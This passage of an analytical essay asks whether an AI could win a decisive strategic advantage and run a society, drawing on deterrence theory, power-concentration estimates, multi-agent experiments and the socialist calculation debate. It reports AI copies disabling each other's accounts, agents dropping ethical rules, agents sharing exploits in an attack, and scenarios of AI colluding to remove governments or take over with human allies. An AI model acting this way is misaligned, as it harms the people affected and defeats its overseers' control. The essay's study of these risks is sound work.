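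Together, these points make it plausible that an AI with an overwhelming lead would use that lead unless its developers had given it reasons to hold back, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI would get such a lead.

### Would progress spread too fast?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a decisive lead is unlikely. In a contribution to Katja Grace's post, he argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or an alliance. A small group with better technology will do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its small size. The group usually does better by selling the technology, because an invention earns more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete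 the rest of the world.

That would bring the team's output to about $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that this would be only a modest fraction. But the increase needed also depends on the starting budget. A company that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold increase to reach $10 trillion, which is easier to imagine.

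Another commenter replied that a project might only need to overpower the armies of the main countries, or could steal what others make, rather than outproduce the world. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal from governments.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the commenters' favourite counterexample to the rule that big groups beat small ones. A few hundred men under Hernán Cortés brought down an empire of millions, with much help from smallpox and a great many native allies. One commenter thought it unclear whether the Spanish had a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, concluded from the conquest that an AI could also have human allies, and that a takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice.

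The economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea of a sudden jump. In nine years of working in AI, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He argued that getting many details right matters far more in most big systems. If so, a single insight is unlikely to put one project far ahead. His experience predates today's models, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues partly agree with him. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they attribute gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many small improvements.

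Even so, small improvements can come quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing hardware gets 1.5 times better for the same money, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Together, these factors increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year. The effect on capability is uncertain. If each further step in capability needs ten times more effective compute than the last, progress is steady. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, or AI speeds up its own development, progress could be explosive until some bottleneck slows it.

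Gradual progress might still produce a decisive lead. Kokotajlo argued for this by analogy with historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), but later wrote that his original argument contained a big mistake. Cotra also argues that when AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability, so a company a few months ahead might soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

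This assumes that the gap in calendar time stays the same. The followers could also use AI researchers to copy the leader faster. If AI made both discovery and copying ten times faster, a three-month lead would shrink to about nine days and give the leader no more advantage than before. The outcome depends on whether secrecy can slow copying more than automation speeds it up.

### How large are the leads in late 2026?

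Cotra wrote in June 2026 that the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier the proprietary models had reached the same scores. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

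Other measures give slightly longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. With a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. On an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. The lag is longest, at six to seven months, in cybersecurity, which would matter a great deal in a conflict (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

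Mozilla also found that the length of tasks that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is quite uncertain, though, since Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

At the current rate of growth, a 93-day lead means having about 1.8 times as much effective compute, which is commercially useful but nowhere near enough for world domination. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took four years, a 93-day lead would equal about six years of progress at the old pace. That is longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted, and the lead would cover many technologies at once.

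These comparisons could understate the leader's advantage in two ways. They cover only released models, so a company that kept its best model to itself would be further ahead than they show. They also leave out computer chips. A country that downloads the best open model but has a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many copies of it, so two countries whose models score the same on a benchmark can still have very unequal power.

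### Would rivals allow it?

Governments would probably intervene if they saw someone gaining a decisive advantage. Bostrom expected states to nationalize promising projects on their own territory, and to steal or destroy foreign ones if they could. In 2014 he worried that they might not notice in time, because AI research needed only a personal computer and he could not rule out a lone hacker succeeding. The large data centres now used to develop AI are much easier to see.

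*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this point, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals have reason to fear that it might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have everyone else at its mercy. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project with cyberattacks on its training runs or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the main AI powers are already in this position.

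Nuclear weapons also make a decisive advantage harder to get than it was in 1946. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly, which would leave rivals at one state's mercy, from lesser forms of dominance that leave nuclear deterrence intact. To get a monopoly, a state would have to find all of its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down every missile they fired. If a rival launched 300 missiles and the defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of stopping them all.

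One weakness of the theory is that sabotage has to come in time. In Bostrom's example, the leader goes from the crossover point to strong superintelligence in three months. Rivals who needed two months to notice, decide and attack would succeed, but they would be too late if the final stage took three weeks. Rivals would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, even though every large developer is trying to build better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining these thresholds among the hardest problems.

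The precedents are mixed too. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let it go ahead. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. An attack on data centres in the United States or China would be much more dangerous for the attacker, though a cyberattack might be less dangerous.

Deterrence also doesn't stop governments from handing over power willingly. Cotra expects every military to become dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If the systems on both sides had goals of their own, they might cooperate to remove both governments, even if neither system was ahead. It is unclear whether the systems would then act as one agent.

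### Power for a few people

An AI that reliably obeyed its owners could also give them a decisive strategic advantage. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The post comes from the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would put the chance of this outcome at about 14 per cent, plus something for cases where they don't.

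The author calls the ranges wide and describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model built on more gut estimates. More than half of the estimated risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company's leader alone add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

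Working through a government would remove that obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, suggest that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to start by seizing the country that leads in AI. The new ruler would take control of that country's army, data centres and nuclear weapons.

Control by fewer than 25 people would not necessarily create a singleton. If those people ruled three hostile blocs, they could still have an arms race. Even one small ruling group might split, as the heirs of Genghis Khan did.

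### The race to build it

A race to build a superintelligent agent is itself a coordination problem. Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50. If both hurry, a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing reduces this to 35. If only one hurries, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent, and the state that hurries wins nine times in ten if there is no disaster. It can expect 76.5 and its careful rival 8.5. Each state does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and can expect 35 each, although they could expect 50 each if both were careful.

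The result depends on how bad the two states think a disaster would be. If they thought it was twice as bad as winning is good, each would do better to be careful even if the other hurried, and no authority would have to force them. States might therefore race only because they disagree about the danger. The proposals to pace AI development are meant to change these incentives, but nobody can yet impose those proposals on every developer.

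A joint project would also end the race, and Bostrom discusses the obstacles to one. Countries have built a space station and a particle collider together, mainly to share the cost. With superintelligence, a country that thought it could win alone might refuse to join, and members might use what they learned in a secret project of their own. A country in the lead could promise to share the results, but its rivals would have to believe the promise. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union once it was ready. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, objecting that the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

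## Would it be free of the conflicts that divide governments?

Agency cost is the loss when the people who carry out orders have different aims from the people who give them. Suppose a province owes its ruler 100 coins a year in tax, and the governor can keep 20 of them without anyone noticing. If the ruler spends 8 coins on an auditor, the governor dares to keep only 5. The agency cost falls from 20 coins to 13, the auditor's 8 plus the 5 still missing. It is unlikely to fall to zero, because the governor can bribe the auditor.

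Such costs limit how large an organization can usefully grow. Size has advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output. But the computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that the costs of coordinating people grow faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size.

To see why, suppose each worker adds 100 to a firm's output and each pair of workers causes 0.1 of friction. The 1,001st worker would add 100 but would form a pair with each of the 1,000 already there, which costs another 100. The firm gains nothing by growing further. If four-fifths of the friction disappeared, the limit would rise to about 5,000. (Most people in a real hierarchy never deal with each other, so the true limit is looser, but orders and reports lose accuracy at every level.)

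In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI could avoid much of this problem because its parts, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole system. It could also keep secrets better, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to recruit or bribe.

### The conspirators' problem

Bostrom considers a group of 100 people in which any 60 could seize power and shut out the other 40. He asks what would then stop 35 of the 60 from shutting out the other 25, and then 20 of the 35 from shutting out the other 15.

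Suppose the 100 people start with one unit of wealth each, every purge destroys a fifth of the remaining wealth, and the survivors share the rest equally. None of the original 60 conspirators knows who will be purged next.

| Purges | People left | Wealth left | Share of each survivor | Average for the original 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 35 | 64 | 1.83 | 1.07 |
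| 3 | 20 | 51.2 | 2.56 | 0.85 |

The 60 would gain if they could promise each other to stop after the first purge. Nobody can enforce that promise, which is the same commitment problem that Svolik found between dictators and their allies. Anyone who expects three purges is better off leaving the existing rules alone, and Bostrom thinks all 100 may uphold them for this reason. If purges destroyed nothing, the average would stay at 1.67 no matter how many purges there were, and only people who dislike risk would hold back.

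The purges can stop before only one person is left. If three conspirators of slightly different strength remain, any two could remove the third. But the weaker of those two would then be alone with someone stronger, so he has a reason to protect the third.

A single unified agent has no partners to fear, so none of this would restrain it. That would make it better at seizing power than a group of people, and would remove one of the protections the other 40 had.

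However, an agent that governed the world would probably consist of many copies of one AI. *AGIs as collectives* predicts that people will copy a single AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person across most mental work) many times to get more work out of it, and will let the copies share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing trends continue for ten years, developers could replace each AI running today with more copies than there are people on Earth. Bostrom's claims would then apply only if a huge population of copies could act as one agent.

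### An organization of copies

Dai thinks a superintelligent agent could come close to being free of these conflicts. He imagines a company in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. The company would not need auditors to catch thieves, or costly ways for workers to prove they are honest, so it could grow much larger than companies do now. If output were all that mattered, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. He adds that a country that put its whole economy under one AGI might outcompete countries that refused.

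The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related case in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people think too much about how clever one model will be and overlook the advantages AIs will have as a group because they are digital, and so easy to copy, merge and scale up. A human firm can't copy its best manager, or give one employee everything another has learned. Dai is mainly concerned with motives, but merging could also reduce differences in what the copies know.

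Shared aims would remove the incentive to bluff, which Fearon identified as one of the causes of war. Copies with the same aim could trust each other to report honestly, though their reports could still be wrong.

But Dai goes too far in also expecting shared aims to prevent bad equilibria in general. In the stag-hunt version of the pollution problem, ten copies that ran the states and cared equally about everyone would still fail to cooperate if they doubted that the others would. They would need a reliable way to communicate, but they would not need fines.

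### Conflicts of aim and errors of fact

Identical programs can have conflicting aims if their goals refer to themselves. Suppose each of the ten copies aims to make "the state I govern" as well off as possible. "I" refers to a different copy in each case, so the original pollution problem returns. Some decision theorists think exact copies should cooperate anyway, because whatever one decides, the others will decide too. Current models don't reliably do this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which AI agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

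Instructions can also set copies against each other. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's work.

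Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the others, or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though in some of these one copy had first won by force. A sensible ruler would not knowingly give such orders, but governments often give similar ones by accident, for instance when they tell one ministry to increase farm output and another to protect the rivers.

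Even dividing up a task can create a conflict of aims. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks at a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following their rules of conduct. Agents working on a narrow part of a task dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and better-behaved agents failed to correct them. An agent that pursues only its own part has, in practice, a different aim from whoever assigned the task, so the harm it does is an agency cost.

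Copies with the same aim can still make mistakes because they know different things. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent or another favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. No agent stood to gain from these errors of fact, so they were not agency costs, and auditors and penalties would not have prevented them.

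Deception can cause either kind of problem. An agent that believes a false report makes an error of fact. In another test, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have spotted the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. If an agent follows new orders slipped to it by an enemy, its aim changes too, so a rival that can't bribe a copy might still turn it against the others.

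Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 officials each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading an order, about ten will misread it. If 1,000 copies all read it the same way, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them will misread it, and otherwise none will. Anthropic saw similar behaviour when 18 of 30 agents working on a game each created a separate version of the code and gave it the same name.

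### A thousand agents and one theorem

Large teams of agents can already work well together when a computer checks their results. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. One researcher and dozens of agents produced it in 11 days. The agents had to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the agents' platform. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The platform solved this with a shared tree of statements that showed the agents what still needed proving.

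In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof without the platform or a researcher to direct them. They gave the team 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September proof. One agent led, and the other 999 took assignments from it, claiming tasks and sharing notes in a common database. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) as the September team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

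Even agents that share an aim need somewhere to work and a way to communicate. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared computer, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the computer ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. They solved this by giving each agent its own virtual computer.

Martin and colleagues also supervised the agents. They gave them no internet access, had a classifier check every command before it ran, and had a monitor review everything the agents did. This supervision is an agency cost, though it was meant to protect people from the agents, not the agents from each other.

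People did more of the organizing at the company Axiom Math, which translated an even longer proof into Lean. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which is about 15,000 pages long and classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code with 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the initial plan they gave the agents, which had 108 milestones.

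Working as a team does not always save effort, even when an agent can check the results. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents coordinated through a shared forum, and a separate agent judged their findings. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the team found were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the places both searched, the two groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

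### Why governing is harder than proving

The work of proving a theorem is unusually easy to divide among agents. The proof checker Lean rejects any false step, so an agent can't pass off an invalid proof as valid. Once the team has a precise statement to prove, one agent can work on it without knowing how the others are proving theirs. Proving a theorem also takes nothing away from anyone else.

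Governments rarely have these advantages. No program can check whether a pension reform is right, and the results may take decades to appear. A road and a hospital may also need the same money. The Fermat experiment shows that 1,000 copies can pursue one goal when a computer checks their work, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with a national budget.

Anthropic got poor results when it gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game, a task without a clear test of success. The games ran at a speed that didn't suit people and were very hard to learn. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Agents running two older models often made conflicting changes to the code and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts, but largely by working on separate files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared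 files and still got most of their work accepted. Anthropic partly blames the models' poor taste in games, which a single agent would probably share, so teamwork was not the only problem.

Older models also struggled to work in pairs. CooperBench, a set of 652 programming tasks, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two agents working together succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks, about half the success rate of one agent working alone. They used up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced conflicts in the code but did not reduce failures. Wrong expectations about the other agent accounted for 42 per cent of failures, broken commitments for 32 per cent and poor communication for 26 per cent. Unlike a state that cheats on a treaty, an agent that broke a commitment gained nothing, because the two agents shared a task.

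### Sharing something scarce

The tests closest to governing are those in which agents must share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers tried to get their changes into a piece of software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the results for two Claude models as percentages of the best possible score. In these results, the agents in a team could message each other.

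| Setting | Single agent, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Single agent, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

The single agent did better in every case, which gives Bostrom and Dai some support. Part of the reason may be that the agents in a team served people who wanted different things, so their aims conflicted. (Whether more capable agents could settle such conflicts by bargaining is a separate question.)

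But some of the teams' failures had little to do with conflicting aims. In the computing test, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the clinic test, some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 57 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, the agent handling the case already had all the facts about the patient's urgency. It often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

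Better instructions solved most of the clinic's problems. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use relevant information from any caller and book before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. The Sonnet 5 teams improved from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent.

These tests were also tiny compared with a country. The clinic's single agent dealt with at most 52 callers and had all their information in one place. An agent that governed billions of people would probably have to divide the work among copies, which could then have the same problems as the teams. More steps could make this worse. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks across 260 set-ups.

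### Loyal to whom?

Agents that work well together may still disobey the people they work for. OpenAI has published cases in which its agents departed from their instructions. In one incident, a group of agents carried out an attack using software exploits they had shared on a message board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others.

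We can't infer from one incident how often agents would inform on each other. But human conspirators always risk betrayal by one of their own, and Bostrom counts the lack of informers as an advantage for an AI, though it could be a serious danger to the AI's owners. Copies that share an aim would have no agency costs among themselves, but owners with a different aim could face very large ones.

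## Would it know enough to coordinate a whole society?

Even if an agent's copies all shared one aim, it would still have to find out what the people it governed wanted and could produce. Since 1920 economists have argued whether any central authority could know enough to run a whole economy. They were arguing about socialism, but most of their points apply to any ruler that tries to direct production.

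### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owned every factory, mine and machine. Its citizens could still swap the goods they consumed, so one cigar might trade for five cigarettes. But nobody could buy or sell a machine, so machines would have no prices.

Mises thought this would leave the state unable to compare methods of production. Suppose it needs more power and can either dam a river or dig a coal mine. The dam takes more cement, and the mine takes more timber and machinery. A private firm would add up the cost of each in money, but the state has no common unit for cement and timber, so it couldn't tell which option was cheaper.

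In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. The board would set a price for every input and tell factory managers to keep their costs as low as possible at those prices. If factories ordered 120 tonnes of steel at 10 a tonne but mills offered only 80, the board would raise the price until orders matched supply, perhaps at 100 tonnes and a price of 12.5 a tonne. Lange credited Mises with making socialists see that they needed proper accounts.

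Lange gave a simpler answer in an essay published in 1967, after his death. He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market was just an old, slow device for doing the same job. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. He also thought that prices based on today's conditions, whether computed or set by a market, were not enough to guide long-term investment, because investment can create new demand, as the television industry does for television sets.

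Friedrich Hayek had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a bigger difficulty than solving the equations is that nobody has all the numbers to put into them. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, and a manager knows of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays. Such facts change daily, and they disappear from official statistics, which lump together goods that differ in quality or location.

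Hayek thought prices pass on just enough of this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them need to know why tin has become scarce.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a partial answer to Mises in linear programming, a method for getting the most out of limited resources. Suppose a planner values a coat at 6 and a towel at 2, and a coat takes 2 kilograms of cotton while a towel takes 1. If cotton is the only limit, the planner should make coats, and each extra kilogram of cotton adds 3 to the total value. That 3 is cotton's "shadow price", and the planner can calculate it without a market. But the planner still needs both values and accurate figures for the cotton, so Hayek's objection remains.

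### What went wrong in the Soviet Union

Soviet planners seldom tried to solve equations like Lange's. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), which draws on internal government records opened to historians after 1991, concludes that Stalin's regime was "indifferent to calculation". Officials at every level relied on intuition, precedent and common sense. They made many formal rules but constantly revised or overrode them.

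Some of the trouble was that Soviet leaders could make only so many decisions. Stalin's ten-man Politburo could settle only a few of the questions that mattered, so it delegated the rest. But officials distrusted their subordinates, who knew that a superior could reverse anything they decided. So even trivial questions went to the top, and Stalin had to make many more decisions than he wanted. Gregory and Harrison call this the "dictator's curse". A machine that could answer a million such questions a day would have much less of this problem.

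Other failures came from missing knowledge. A plan could set a target for shoes, but planners in Moscow did not know which sizes a shop in Smolensk would run out of. Soviet prices did not reflect scarcity, so they gave planners little help.

Not every shortage comes from missing knowledge, though. In his foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the economist Yuri Maltsev cites official figures that 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state distribution. Empty shelves are easy to see, and under Lange's rule, planners would have raised the price, but the government often chose not to. When it did raise meat and butter prices in 1962, workers in Novocherkassk went on strike and troops shot some of them.

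False reporting was a separate problem. Rulers have often heard only what their subordinates dared to tell them, but Soviet managers also routinely lied about output, a practice Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". If the plan called for 100 tonnes of steel and a plant made 70, the manager reported 100 and collected the bonus. *Pripiski (plan fraud)* (Harrison, 2016) draws on the records of 59 trials and 88 Communist Party investigations between 1943 and 1962.

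The customer who was short of 30 tonnes had reason to complain, so the manager usually needed the customer's help. Some customers signed for steel they had not received because they hoped to get it later and feared the supplier would treat them even worse if they refused. Farms sold butter to the state, bought it back and sold it again, so the same butter counted towards the plan several times.

Harrison found that the managers' fraud came in waves, which made even the yearly changes in output hard to trust. If every manager had always exaggerated by a tenth, the planners could have corrected for it.

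Stalin's goals caused some of the suffering. Gregory and Harrison think he tried to maximize the surplus left after people had consumed enough to keep working and not revolt. Better computers and honest managers would have helped him do that more efficiently. The Soviet record is weaker evidence against planning for people's benefit than it first appears, because the government often had other aims.

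### A thousand years to make one plan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long a computer would need to do what Kantorovich had hoped for. For a problem with *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and a permitted error of *ε*, the best guarantee he cites for the number of steps is proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*).

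If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, *n*, the time grows as *n*^3.5. Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps, because the time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the time.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many quantities in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long.

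The fastest supercomputers now do more than a billion billion calculations a second, roughly ten million times as many as a good desktop did in 2012. The table shows what that would mean if they could divide the work perfectly.

| Places or dates for each product | 2012 desktop | Computer ten million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Far less than a second |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 53 minutes |
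| 1,000,000 | 32 trillion years | 3.2 million years |

Real computers can't divide the work perfectly, and starting from three minutes instead of one second would raise the estimate from 53 minutes to about a week. Even so, Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years no longer looks like a serious obstacle. A plan that also specified the day each good was needed could still take too long to compute by this method.

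Software has also improved. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as *n*^2.4, which would cut the desktop's thousand years to about six months. Its overheads are too large for practical programs to use it. But in tests published in 2025, Google's program PDLP solved eight of eleven very large problems to within 1 per cent, each in under six days on one machine. The largest of the eleven had 6.3 billion non-zero entries, each linking one quantity to one constraint. If each of the 12 billion quantities in Shalizi's plan appeared in ten constraints, the plan would have 120 billion entries, about 19 times as many.

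These methods require costs to rise smoothly with output, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Markets don't solve them perfectly either, since high fixed costs often lead to monopolies.

A planner could save time by splitting the economy into parts and planning each one separately. Shalizi points out that the parts would then be much like firms, and the mismatches between them much like the disorder of a market. Letting the parts trade at agreed prices would reduce the mismatches. A superintelligent planner might therefore use prices among its own copies just to save calculation.

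In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi describes the difficulties of computing a plan as a matter of scale, not principle. He thinks planning already works when the problem is small enough, the objective is clear and the data are good. More computing power would let planners handle larger problems, but they would still need a clear objective and good data.

### Could sensors replace prices?

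Computation can be centralized even when the knowledge it requires is spread among many people. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) notes that an auctioneer can calculate the result of a sale centrally, but first has to collect bids from people who each know only their own. Hayek doubted that a planner could ever collect enough knowledge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) presents his argument as a limit on what a single mind can know, as well as a complaint that planning is inefficient.

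*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is weakening this limit. Cameras, sales records and transcripts of experts at work can capture knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and a central AI can read far more of it than a human manager could. Hayek's shipper knew about the half-empty steamer because he was there, but a tracking system can now send the same information to a head office on another continent.

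They build a model of a head office and its branch managers to show when central control is better. Coordination by the head office multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*. A manager working alone would still get a share *α* of that effort's uncoordinated value, so managers have a stronger reason to make an effort when they own their branches. With two branches, central ownership is sure to be better if *λ* is greater than 1 + 3*α*. If *α* is 0.2, this means that coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 per cent.

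This result assumes that the head office can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If it can't, in the model it is better to leave the branches to their managers, as Hayek would have recommended. Limited attention also makes central control less attractive. For a chain with many branches, the threshold is roughly 1 + *α* if the head office can track all of them, and four times that if it can track only a quarter. AI lowers the threshold by letting the head office track more branches.

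Retailers began centralizing decisions long before current AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite in 1987, and its head office came to decide what each store stocked.

But Walmart buys from suppliers who charge market prices and sells to customers who can shop elsewhere. Mises made a similar point in 1920 about state-owned firms, which he thought could keep sensible accounts as long as they operated inside a market economy, because they could use its prices. Walmart's success therefore shows that an organization can plan a great deal internally, but not that it could do without prices.

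Sales records are also informative because customers have to pay. Someone who buys a coat for $80 has shown that it is worth at least that much to them. If the coats were free, taking one would show only that it was worth carrying home. A planner might learn more by asking people, or by predicting their choices from those of similar people. It could also keep markets for consumer goods, as Mises and Lange both assumed it would. Sensors could probably replace prices between factories more easily than prices in shops.

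Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge other limits. AI may do badly in rare situations that leave little data, and it may struggle to predict unusual tastes. Signals take time to travel, so a local machine will sometimes have to act before the centre can reply. They expect these limits to matter less as AI improves.

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI might have the opposite effect. In his reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much unwritten knowledge is held by headquarters, such as how to forecast demand or manage suppliers. A café owner with a good AI might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of head offices and branches can tell us much about command economies. The outcome may depend on who has the best AI. If everyone has access to it, small firms gain too, but a ruler who kept it from them would have an advantage over them.

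A planner might also damage its own sources of knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who add a little to shared knowledge whenever they make the effort to learn about their own situation. Good AI advice gives them less reason to make that effort, so they make less of it. In the model, shared knowledge can eventually disappear even though the personal advice remains excellent, and more accurate advice can leave people worse off. This result depends on shared knowledge coming from people. An AI that did its own experiments could make some of the discoveries that people no longer made, though it might still miss what they would have noticed about their own lives.

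### A planner that wins in simulation

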